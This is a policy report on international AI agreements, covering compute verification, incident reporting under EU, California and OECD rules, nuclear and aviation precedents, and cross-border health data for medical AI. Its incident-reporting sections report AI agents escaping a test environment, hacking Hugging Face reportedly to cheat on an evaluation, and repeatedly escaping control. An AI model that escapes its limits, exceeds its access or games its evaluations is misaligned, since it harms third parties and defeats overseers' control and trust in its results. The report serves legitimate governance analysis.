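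Harack and colleagues classify rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. They think states could already verify simpler agreements, such as one to pool resources for a joint project. Ansari is less optimistic because the methods that treaties most need, including counters in chips and proof of how a developer trained a model, are the least mature. The counters would take five and a half to eight years to become widespread, according to the estimate in the table.

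These views are closer than they appear, and Scher is one of Harack's co-authors. The disagreement is partly about how much ordinary AI use an agreement may disrupt. States willing to shut down doubtful data centres could begin with registers, inspectors and power meters, but those that want their companies to carry on normally would need tools that can distinguish permitted from banned work, and such tools require more engineering. Separate devices would avoid the long wait for new chips, but Baker and colleagues warn that the most thorough network taps would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around existing chips.

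### The conflict between inspection and secrecy

A first agreement could require countries to give warning of large training runs rather than limit them. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a threshold and let a joint body monitor it. Even this could fail because, as Coe and Vaynman describe, checking compliance can conflict with protecting secrets. Records showing that a run stayed below the threshold might also reveal how quickly a country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how its best laboratory organises its work. A rival could store the data and learn more from it later with better AI.

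Daley argues that better monitoring can make agreement harder. A state that fears spying provides less data, which leaves its rivals less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand more access, and the fear of spying grows. In talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Each government based its number on a political judgement about how much doubt it could accept, not on seismology.

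Engineers can reduce the conflict by limiting what inspectors learn. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how inspectors once measured the neutrons from a Soviet missile's warheads to tell whether it was a banned missile or a permitted one that looked the same. For AI, Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that rival states would build and guard together. A company would send its data there, and fingerprints recorded earlier would prove that the data was genuine. The inspectors' software would then check the data, and only the result would leave the building. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to work out how to build one.

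The monitoring devices could contain hidden tools for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on simple designs, limit what the devices can transmit and take some apart at random. Daley also wants the inspected state to be able to check for itself what information has left. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks, but that doesn't show that the methods would withstand a hostile state. And no device could stop an intelligence agency from combining permitted data with what it already knows.

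States could reduce the problem by keeping AI chips away from secret military equipment, as Harack and colleagues advise. They might also want to exempt military data centres altogether, much as the Council of Europe's convention excludes defence. But an exempt site with 32,000 chips could carry out the banned run in the example, so any exemption would have to be small, or inspectors would at least have to be allowed to count the chips.

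How willing a state is to open its data centres may also depend on who inspects them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found in data on 33 arms control treaties that two-country agreements nearly always relied on the parties to inspect each other, while larger ones used an international body about half the time. An international body may seem less likely to spy, but it lacks the intelligence services of a major power. Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour a new international inspectorate that would monitor computing continuously and visit when the data looked wrong. Some anomalies would lead to a visit automatically, so that no government had to accuse a powerful one. States would have to agree beforehand how large an anomaly should trigger a visit, and that could be as contentious as the number of inspections was in 1963.

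## What safety information could states share?

Governments that won't open their data centres to inspectors could still share what they know about AI models. Some of this information is safe to publish, but some would help attackers as much as regulators, so an agreement would need separate rules for each kind.

### What to publish and what to restrict

| Information | Who gains | What could leak | Suitable rule |
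|---|---|---|---|
| **Test methods** | Countries and developers that cannot design their own tests | Test questions that developers could train on | Publish the methods, but share the questions only among institutes |
| **Summary results** | Regulators and buyers with no testers of their own | Which model is best at hacking, for example | Publish, after a delay if a flaw still needs repair |
| **Incident reports** | Possible victims and other developers | Unrepaired flaws, trade secrets, personal data | Send to authorities quickly and publish an edited version later |
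| **Detailed findings on dangerous capabilities** | AI safety institutes and agencies that defend against attacks | Instructions for an attack | Named recipients only |
| **Model weights** | Testers who need full access | The model itself | Bring the testers to the model and send no copies |

These kinds of information are not always easy to separate. The Paris Declaration, as published by the Government of the Netherlands, suggests that a public repository could hold "red-teaming protocols", which are instructions for attacking a model to find its weaknesses. A general protocol is fairly harmless, but one that includes successful prompts would help anyone get around the same model's safeguards. Software security researchers face a similar problem, and many give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it.

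Institutes could share their conclusions about dangerous capabilities without sharing the methods. If British testers found that a model could help an amateur make a toxin, they could tell every health ministry about the danger and which purchases to watch for, but give the transcripts only to the few specialists who need them.

Governments should choose in advance which specialists can receive sensitive details. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked two scientific journals to leave out details of experiments that had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets through the air. The board wanted the details to go only to people who needed them, but no system existed for this and nobody could set one up quickly. Both journals published the experiments in 2012, including the methods.

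Model weights need the strictest rule because nobody can recall a stolen copy. If ten institutes each held a copy with a 1% chance of being stolen in any year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 10% in the first year (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and about 39% over five years. Institutes can avoid most of this risk by testing on the developer's servers.

### Three systems for reporting incidents

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, or escapes its intended limits. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a secure test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. They were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite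 trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe the attackers as a swarm of 700 agents.

The EU and California both require developers to report some incidents. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). A voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines of two to fifteen days (Mondaq's *EU AI Act European Commission Publishes General Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The deadline is two days for damage to critical infrastructure (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*) and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. California sets its deadlines in the law itself, which Counsel Stack reproduces.

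The OECD has written a common form for incident reports but cannot require anyone to fill it in. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) reduced 88 possible questions to 29, of which seven are mandatory.

| | EU general-purpose model rules | California frontier law | OECD framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who reports** | Providers of models with "systemic risk" | Frontier developers; the public may also report | Anyone |
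| **What counts** | Serious incidents, such as deaths or lasting damage to infrastructure | "Critical safety incidents", mostly involving injury, death or catastrophe | Harm, or an event that could plausibly lead to harm |
| **Deadline** | No undue delay; 2–15 days under the Code | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life or of serious injury | None |
| **Recipient** | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | State Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority, such as the police, in urgent cases | Whichever body adopts the form |
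| **Status in December 2026** | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | In force since January 2026; first annual summary due from January 2027 | Voluntary, approved in December 2024 |

### What an incident-reporting duty has to settle

The three systems treat the Hugging Face attack differently. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the attack fell below its reporting threshold, presumably because nobody was killed or injured. A loss of control meets the threshold if it causes death or bodily injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also meets it, but the California State Assembly described these as risks that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

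Lawyers are less sure what the EU requires companies to report. OpenAI filed a serious incident report there, but Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the AI Act required one. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Under the OECD's definitions, the attack was at least a hazard, because a swarm of agents breaking into other people's computers could plausibly cause harm.

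An international agreement should use the wider definition for frontier models, because near misses are often the most useful warnings and a regulator that is told only about deaths will learn of the danger too late. But even a wide definition will miss some harms if it covers only single events. A chatbot that slightly worsens the mental health of a million users may never cause one event serious enough to report.

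**Severity.** The OECD form has five levels, from "hazard" to "disaster". A scale helps officials decide what to read first and how quickly to alert others, but early ratings are often wrong. Japan rated the Fukushima nuclear accident at level 4 of 7 the day after the tsunami in 2011, then raised it to 5 within a week and to 7 a month later. Developers should be able to send a provisional report quickly and correct it afterwards, as California allows.

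California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that doesn't look for incidents has nothing to report. The deadline therefore has little effect without some duty to monitor for them. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring during training and testing, a year after lobbying against the state's law. Quiroz-Gutierrez also quotes the view that such a requirement could burden smaller competitors, which may be right.

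The OECD's seven mandatory questions do not cover the date, the country, the model's name or its developer. A hospital regulator in Nairobi could receive a report that answers all seven and still not know whether Kenyan hospitals used the same model. Perset and colleagues expect some authorities to make more questions mandatory, and these four seem the obvious ones to add. Answers to the optional question on how to reproduce the incident should go only to trusted recipients until the developer has fixed the flaw.

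The European Commission aims to follow the OECD framework where possible in its draft guidance on high-risk systems, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025). But Tanner and colleagues report that the EU has postponed its rules for these systems by 16 months.

Neither legal duty guarantees that a warning reaches the rest of the world. California may pass reports to its legislature, governor, state agencies and the federal government, but the law does not mention foreign governments. Ziosi (2026) notes in *Trust but Verify* that New York and Illinois have produced similar frameworks, so American developers may soon report one incident to several states while Canada receives no report. G7 leaders discussed incident sharing in June 2026, and the Paris signatories supported early warning in November. An agreement would have to turn this interest into a duty to pass on serious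 reports.

**Confidentiality and protection.** California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymous totals. There are so few frontier developers, though, that readers may easily guess which company an anonymous report describes. The state also protects some employees who report dangers, but late amendments narrowed this group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The final text mainly covers staff whose job is to manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed that a model had escaped might have less protection.

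### The nuclear notification convention

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union told its neighbours nothing. Two days later, contamination on workers' shoes set off radiation alarms at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, and the Soviet government admitted the accident that evening. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after the explosion, and it took effect in October 1986.

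The convention applies when a release of radioactive material crosses or may cross a border and could affect safety in another country. The state where the accident happened must "forthwith" notify the countries that may be affected, either directly or through the IAEA. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and then supply what it knows about the cause, the release, the weather and its protective measures. It must also answer other governments' questions promptly. The duty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, though states may report them voluntarily.

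Each state also has to name a contact point that others can reach at any hour. This requirement is modest but matters in a crisis. Lim and Kok write that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The two governments now plan an incident channel, which would need staff available to answer it.

The convention's record is mixed. During the Fukushima accident, Japan sent information to the IAEA, which passed it on to other governments. But South Korea complained that Japan had not warned it before releasing slightly radioactive water into the sea. In 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of ruthenium-106, at levels too low to harm anyone there. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large reprocessing plant. Russia denied any accident at the plant, and no state reported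 one under the convention.

The notifying state decides for itself whether a radioactive release could matter abroad, and the convention sets no penalty for failing to notify. An AI convention could narrow this discretion by listing events that always require notice, such as the theft of a frontier model's weights or a model breaking into computers in another country. It would also need its own test of which countries are affected, because an escaped model can reach any country with an internet connection, while fallout spreads with the wind. A central body should therefore probably alert every member at once.

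The speed of the negotiations gives some hope that states could also agree quickly on AI, but Chernobyl had already left governments in little doubt about the danger. The terms also required much less than an arms control treaty would. A state had to report an accident, but it did not have to shut any reactors or let inspectors in.

### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain six weeks earlier after a similar misunderstanding. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

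The American aviation regulator began collecting reports of such near misses in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the following year. Its staff remove names and other identifying details before adding a report to a public database. If a pilot reports an unintentional breach of the rules within ten days, the regulator will normally waive the penalty. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

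NASA has received more than two million reports since 1976 and now gets about 100,000 a year. These figures show that people will report their own errors in large numbers if they trust the recipient. They don't measure how often mistakes happen, because pilots choose what to report.

Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. Courts can still punish negligence in separate proceedings. The country where the aircraft crashed normally leads the investigation, and the countries where it was designed, built or registered, or where its operator is based, may send representatives. An AI agreement could similarly give a country where a foreign model caused harm the right to lead the investigation, with the developer's government taking part.

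California separates incident reporting from enforcement less clearly. Its attorney general may handle incident reports and can also take developers to court, so a company's lawyers might advise it to report as little as the law allows. Act legal notes that reporting an incident under the EU rules is not an admission of wrongdoing. This helps, but a company could still be sued over what its report reveals.

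NASA's system protects individual pilots and would need changes for AI, because a company given the same protection could escape the consequences of recklessness by reporting it first. A better rule might bar authorities from using the report as evidence but still let them investigate the conduct. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which compares nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, considers both mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. A country could have both by legally requiring developers to report and giving their engineers a confidential channel.

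### Would states and companies hide incidents?

Some companies and states would certainly mislead regulators or withhold safety information. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its employees had misled the American regulator about software later involved in two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. Under ICAO's rules, states should publish a final report on a crash within a year if possible, but China had not published one three years after a China Eastern airliner crashed in 2022.

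AI companies' reporting record is mixed. OpenAI filed a report in Europe that it may not have been required to file, but it filed no formal report on a later security incident known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv adds that the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it, so the lack of a formal report does not prove concealment.

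California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that, according to the lawsuit, OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of all the incidents. The lawsuit also alleges that OpenAI ignored signs of an escape in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected. No court has yet ruled on the case, but the alleged number of incidents suggests that a narrow reporting duty can miss many of them.

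Penalties also affect whether companies report incidents. Suppose a company expects an incident report to cost it $10 million in lost business and sees a 20% chance that regulators would discover a concealed incident. The penalty would have to exceed $50 million before reporting was cheaper than concealment. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The EU can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

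Even with larger fines, someone would still have to detect the incident. Swedish instruments revealed the Chernobyl accident, and flight recorders survive most crashes. AI incidents sometimes have outside witnesses, such as a company whose servers a model has attacked, but a model that escapes its limits inside the developer's network may leave evidence only there. An agreement would depend on required monitoring, protected whistleblowers and outside evaluators with access to the logs to detect such cases. California may move in this direction. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends wider incident reporting and independent checks throughout a model's development.

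A government might also hide an incident to protect its leading company. Other states can partly avoid this problem by requiring companies that sell in their markets to report to them directly, as the EU does. The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It is now investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies, but lawyers dispute how far the AI Act reaches (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*).

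## What would an agreement on health data for research have to settle?

Researchers want health records so they can build and test medical AI, but these records are harder to share than incident reports because they describe patients rather than AI models. An agreement would have to reconcile national laws on moving the data and decide what the hospitals and countries that supply it should get in return.

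### Why one country's records are not enough

Some diseases are too rare for any one country to study well. If a disease affects one person in 500,000, Norway has about 11 patients and the whole EU about 900. A researcher who wanted 1,000 cases to train a diagnostic model would need data from outside the EU. Rare diseases together affect roughly 300 million people.

For common diseases, a model trained on one population may do badly on another. In 2022 Roxana Daneshjou of Stanford University and colleagues tested three skin cancer algorithms on 656 photographs of diagnosed skin lesions. They measured how often each algorithm would rank a random malignant lesion above a random benign one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best algorithm scored 0.72 on the lightest skin and 0.57 on the darkest. Another scored 0.61 on the lightest skin and did no better than guessing on the darkest, at 0.50.

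Further training on the more varied photographs closed the gap, which suggests that the original training data largely caused it. But all the photographs came from Stanford's clinics, only 48 showed malignant lesions on the darkest skin, and newer models may do better.

More data can also make a model's results misleading if nobody checks where the data came from. John Zech and colleagues found in 2018 that a neural network could identify, with more than 99.9% accuracy, which of two American hospital systems had taken a chest X-ray. Pneumonia was far more common in one system's images than in the other's, so a network could appear to diagnose pneumonia partly by identifying the hospital system. Researchers therefore need records from many places and need to test the finished model in places that supplied none.

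### What European, American and Chinese rules allow

The EU adopted the European Health Data Space in February 2025. It will let researchers use health records from any member state under common rules, for purposes that include training and testing AI. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)197* (2025) reproduces the regulation.

A researcher will apply to a national health data access body, explaining who will use the data, why, and for how long. The body has three months to decide and can extend this by three more. If it approves the request, it issues a permit and collects the data from hospitals and other holders. They must supply the data even if it contains trade secrets, unless the body finds a serious risk that it cannot reduce. The researcher then works in a secure processing environment, a closed computer system that records what each user does. Officials check every download,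 and only non-personal data may leave the system.

Nobody may use the data for advertising or to set insurance premiums. A company that does so, or that tries to identify patients, faces a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Patients can opt out without giving a reason, but this does not affect permits that officials have already issued. If a patient opts out after a company receives its permit, the patient's data may still be used for training.

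Most of these research rules apply from March 2029. Those for genetic and clinical trial data follow in March 2031, and countries outside the EU can connect their own systems from March 2035. Researchers in those countries may be able to apply earlier, but only if the European Commission finds that their country gives Europeans access on terms no more restrictive than the EU's. This condition seems fair between Europe and Japan, but a country with paper records and no access body could not meet it, even if it wanted to.

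The United States controls who receives the data. The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) took effect in April 2025 and restricts commercial dealings that would give "countries of concern" (China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela) access to Americans' data in bulk. The rule was still in the eCFR, the government's online legal code, in July 2026, under the title *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data*.

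Genomic data counts as "bulk" when it covers more than 100 Americans over 12 months, and health data when it covers more than 10,000. The rule applies even if the data is anonymised or encrypted. An American company may not sell or license bulk data of either kind to a Chinese one. It may hire a Chinese contractor to process health records, but not genomic data, if it follows set security requirements. A company that sells such data to a European buyer must make the buyer promise not to resell it to a country of concern.

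The Department of Justice's rule exempts federally funded research. A hospital can legally hire a Chinese laboratory for genomic research under a federal grant, but the same contract would be illegal if a charity were paying. COGR's *Response to DOJ NPRM*, a submission from an association of American research universities, objected that the proposed rule had no exemption for research without federal funding. The final rule did not add a general exemption for such research, but it concerns commercial transactions, so an unpaid exchange between scientists may fall outside it. Federal funding does not always secure access to data, because the National Institutes of Health bars institutions in countries of concern from its controlled databases even where the Department of Justice would allow access, according to the University of Washington's *Exempt Data Transactions*.

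A Chinese regulation on human genetic resources that took effect in 2019 bars all foreign organisations from collecting genetic material in China or sending it abroad themselves. They must work with a Chinese partner, which has to notify the authorities and submit a backup copy before giving them genetic information. Detailed rules from 2023 require a security review for sharing the sequenced genomes of more than 500 people. The 2023 rules don't cover ordinary clinical records and scans, but these fall under China's general controls on exporting personal data.

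| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is restricted** | All users of the new system | Six countries of concern, and people and companies tied to them | All foreign organisations |
| **Genomic data** | Available with a permit from 2031 | Ban on commercial transfers above 100 people | Notification; security review above 500 people |
| **Other health data** | Mostly available with a permit from 2029 | Ban on sales above 10,000 people; contractors allowed with safeguards | Official assessment from 10,000 people a year |
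| **Usual route for research** | Secure processing environment | Federal funding or another exemption | Chinese partner |

Suppose hospitals in Germany, the United States and China have each sequenced the genomes of 600 patients with the same rare disease and want to license the data to one another. The American hospital could not license its data to the Chinese one, because 600 patients is above the limit of 100. The Chinese hospital would need a security review. The German hospital could still negotiate a separate contract under EU privacy law, because the Health Data Space does not replace such arrangements. Data obtained with a Health Data Space permit, however, would have to stay in the secure environment.

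Rare diseases also make anonymity harder to achieve. The EU regulation allows extra protection for anonymised data that leaves the EU if someone might still identify the patients, particularly when there are few of them. This protection is sensible, since a neighbour could recognise the only child in a district who has a certain disorder. But the strictest rules may then apply to the diseases for which international data is most useful.

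A treaty could remove part of the American obstacle. The rule exempts transfers that an international agreement requires or authorises, if the United States is a party to it. It already names the World Health Organization's framework for sharing flu viruses as an exemption. A binding agreement on health data could therefore allow American and Chinese researchers to share data legally, which a declaration like the one signed in Paris probably could not. But Congress or the president would have to want this, and the rule is meant to keep such data away from China.

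### Training a model without moving the records

Researchers can avoid some of these transfers through federated learning, which means training one model on data held in several places without moving the data. It usually works like this:

1. The hospitals agree on a question, put their records into the same format and choose a model.
2. A coordinating server sends each hospital an identical copy of the model.
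3. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients.
4. Each hospital returns the changes to the model's weights, but no patient records.
5. The server averages the changes and sends out the improved model for another round. The rounds continue until the model stops improving.

The averaging step affects whose patients the model serves best. Suppose three hospitals want to know how strongly a blood marker predicts heart disease, and their model has a single coefficient. A hospital with 1,000 patients finds a value of 0.2, one with 3,000 finds 0.4, and one with 6,000 finds 0.5. If the server weights each result by the number of patients, it gets:

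(1,000 × 0.2 + 3,000 × 0.4 + 6,000 × 0.5) ÷ 10,000 = 0.44

The smallest hospital's patients count for a tenth of the result. If the marker really does matter less for them, the shared model gives it more than twice the importance it should have for those patients, while being nearly right for the largest hospital. Weighting the hospitals equally would produce a value of 0.37, which is still wrong for both, though closer for the smallest hospital and further off for the largest.

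The low value could also be due to chance, because an estimate from 1,000 patients is about 2.4 times as uncertain as one from 6,000. Researchers can test this by repeating the analysis on new patients. If the difference is real, the smallest hospital can adjust the shared model to its own population. An agreement could require researchers to publish results for each site, since an average would hide the problem.

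The method works on a large scale. In 2022 Sarthak Pati, Ujjwal Baid and colleagues used scans from 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents to train a model to outline glioblastoma, a rare and aggressive brain cancer. Compared with a model trained on public scans from 231 patients, the federated model was 33% better at outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons would target and 23% better at outlining the whole tumour.

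That comparison mostly shows the value of having 27 times as many patients, and doesn't show whether federated learning works as well as pooling all the scans in one place. Micah Sheller and colleagues tested this in 2020 with brain scans from ten institutions, and found that the federated model reached 99% of the quality of one trained on pooled data. The result may not carry over to hospitals whose patients and equipment differ more.

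Hospitals can use a similar arrangement to test a finished model. Maximilian Zenk and colleagues reported in 2025 on a competition in which 32 institutions around the world ran tumour-outlining algorithms on their own scans. The algorithms did well on average but failed badly in some cases. This kind of test may be more useful than joint training to a health ministry in Nairobi, because the ministry could learn how a foreign model performs on Kenyan patients without sending their scans abroad.

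Federated learning requires each hospital to have digital records, computers that can train the model, and specialists to label the data consistently. Many hospitals in poorer countries lack all of these, so a network that any hospital may join could still consist mainly of rich ones. Shared funding for equipment and staff would probably do more to change that than open membership.

### What a model can reveal about patients

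Keeping the records at the hospital does not guarantee privacy, because the changes to a model depend on the data that produced them. In 2019 Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han showed that an attacker could start with random noise and alter it until it produced the same changes as the real data. The result was sometimes an almost exact copy of a training image.

Attacks like this are harder in practice. Ali Hatamizadeh and colleagues found in 2023 that earlier attacks did not work against a common way of training medical models, but then designed one that did. The danger is greatest when an update is based on only a few patients, as it often would be for a rare disease.

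Hospitals can hide their individual updates with random numbers that cancel out. In the heart disease example, the three hospitals contribute 200, 1,200 and 3,000 to the total before the server divides by 10,000. The smallest hospital could add 5,000 to its figure while the middle one subtracted 5,000. The server would receive 5,200, −3,800 and 3,000, which still add up to 4,400 but don't reveal what either of those two hospitals found. If the two larger hospitals worked together, they could subtract their own figures from the total and recover the 200, so the protection is stronger with 71 sites than with three.

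Another defence, differential privacy, adds random noise so that no single patient's data can change the result much. Adding more noise improves privacy but makes the model less accurate. Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov found in 2019 that accuracy drops most for groups that are small in the training data. A rule that required a lot of noise could therefore harm the patients that international research should help.

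A finished model can also reveal its training data. The Department of Justice's rule *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data* gives the example of a chatbot that can reproduce the health records it was trained on. If the chatbot's American developer knows or should know this and sells subscriptions to its Chinese parent company, the developer is illegally selling the records. In the EU, officials would have to decide whether a model's weights count as non-personal data before a researcher could take them out of the secure environment. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous.

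Researchers in different countries could therefore train a model together and then find that one of them is not allowed to take it back to their own country. An agreement could prevent this by setting a common test for leaks, which would specify the attacks to try, who carries them out and how successful an attack can be before the model fails. Average success is a poor measure because, as Nicholas Carlini and colleagues pointed out in 2022, an attack that does little better than guessing overall may still identify a few people with near certainty. The limit should apply to the patients who are easiest to identify. A model that passed could then move freely between the participating countries.

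### How Indonesia changed the terms for flu samples

Even if researchers solved the privacy problem, a country might still refuse to take part because it expected to get nothing back. This has already happened with flu viruses.

Since 1952, laboratories around the world have sent flu samples to a World Health Organization (WHO) network, and companies have used them to develop vaccines. In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu, which had killed more people there than in any other country. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian virus without the country's permission. In a pandemic, rich countries would probably have bought most of the vaccine before Indonesia could get any.

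Other governments argued that Indonesia was putting everyone at risk, including its own people, because scientists needed recent samples to notice dangerous mutations. Those governments were right about the risk, but Indonesia had little else to bargain with. Its refusal to share samples led to four years of negotiations on what suppliers should receive.

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011, agreeing to share flu viruses that could cause a human pandemic. A vaccine or antiviral manufacturer that wants samples must sign a contract with WHO and choose at least two commitments from a list. For example, it can promise to donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it is produced, reserve at least 10% for WHO at an affordable price, or license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. Companies that use the virus-sharing network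 also pay contributions, which should cover half of its running costs. That half was originally estimated at $28 million a year.

The contracts bind the companies before a pandemic starts, when they do not yet know whether they will have a valuable vaccine. This timing is probably the framework's best feature, because a company has much less reason to make concessions once governments are competing for its product. Nobody knows how well the promises would hold, because there has been no flu pandemic since 2011. A government could still block exports from a factory on its territory.

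The framework also has a loophole. A company must sign a contract to receive a physical virus, but it can now make some vaccines from the virus's genetic sequence, which it may be able to download without signing anything. Health data would be even harder to control, because an AI developer no longer needs the records once it has trained its model.

### The unfinished annex to the Pandemic Agreement

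WHO's members tried to extend the bargain to other diseases in the Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted in May 2025 after COVID-19. Participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20% of the vaccines, medicines and tests they make in a pandemic, and would donate at least half of that. The negotiators left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, which means that those who supply data or samples receive a share of what others make from them. WHO (2026) describes the aim as sharing pathogens and benefits "on equal footing".

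The annex is still unfinished. According to the regional health agency PAHO, countries can sign the Pandemic Agreement only after they have adopted the annex. Negotiators had a first draft in October 2025 but missed their May 2026 deadline, and the World Health Assembly gave them another year.

*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the two main proposals, from a group of African countries and from the EU. Both include a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO, existing sequence databases and legally binding contracts. They differ on where to keep samples and data, the conditions for using them, and when users start to owe something in return. The timing is especially important. If the duty starts when a company downloads a sequence, many companies will owe something for data they never use. If it starts only when a company sells a product, someone has to show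 that the product came from the data.

Another dispute is whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or only minimum terms for WHO to use when it negotiates with each manufacturer. Buder reports that more than 80 countries, many of them African, had submitted draft contracts by December 2025. Standard contracts would give suppliers more certainty about what they will receive. Individually negotiated contracts could suit different companies better, but a large manufacturer might negotiate easier terms.

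Developing countries were united on the need for binding contracts when the eighth round of talks opened in September 2026, according to *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026). The round ended without consensus. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reported that delegates were calm and their positions were moving closer, but that they were still discussing which pathogens to cover and whether to leave flu to the 2011 framework. After a ninth round in November, countries still aimed to finish in time for the assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

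The United States left WHO in January 2026 and seems unlikely to join the agreement. American manufacturers could still take part by signing contracts with WHO themselves. Under an AI agreement, American developers could likewise sign contracts in return for access to data they could not easily get elsewhere.

Talks on similar questions for AI could also be delayed. Governments had just been through a pandemic and had agreed on a target of 20%, yet they could not settle the terms within a year. If an AI treaty depends on an unfinished annex about health data, a dispute over royalties could hold up rules on dangerous models. Negotiators could avoid this by putting health data in a separate protocol that enters into force on its own.

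### Open data or conditional access?

Hardly anyone wants to publish identifiable patient records. Supporters of open data want any qualified researcher to have access without paying or promising anything except to protect patients. Supporters of conditional access want users to first agree to terms such as sharing profits or providing cheap access to any resulting product.

Speed is a strong argument for openness. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. Moderna finalized its vaccine design two days later, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. A month spent negotiating contracts could have led to many deaths. Contracts agreed in advance, like those for flu, would avoid most of this delay, but only for pathogens and uses that negotiators had foreseen.

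Open data also lets people make discoveries that its suppliers never expected. DeepMind trained AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, on about 170,000 structures that scientists had deposited in a free public database over several decades. If each laboratory had demanded its own contract, DeepMind might have had to do without much of the data. Large companies can afford lawyers to negotiate such contracts, but a university in Ghana might have to give up. Conditions meant to protect poorer countries could therefore shut out those countries' own researchers.

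Data also differs from a vaccine dose because it can be used more than once. A Kenyan hospital that shares a scan still has the scan, so supporters of openness can argue that the hospital loses nothing.

One objection to sharing is that a Kenyan hospital loses its bargaining power, because a developer that already has the data has little reason to offer Kenya a discount on the product. COVID-19 gave poorer countries good reason to worry about this. Scientists around the world shared virus sequences freely, yet by the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a vaccine dose. When researchers in South Africa and Botswana reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, other governments banned travel from southern Africa within days. A country that expects a travel ban in response may wait longer to share its findings next time.

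Free access can also be unequal in practice. If anyone may use a set of records but training a competitive model costs millions, the companies that already have chips and engineers will capture most of the value. This fits the wider complaint that developing countries supply data and then buy the products made from it.

A compromise between these positions is workable for pathogens. GISAID, a database that opened in 2008, gives registered users free and rapid access to virus sequences, but users must credit the laboratories that supplied the sequences and try to collaborate with them. Scientists have used it to share millions of coronavirus sequences. Credit and collaboration are valuable to researchers, but they do not provide anyone with vaccines.

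### What suppliers of health data could receive

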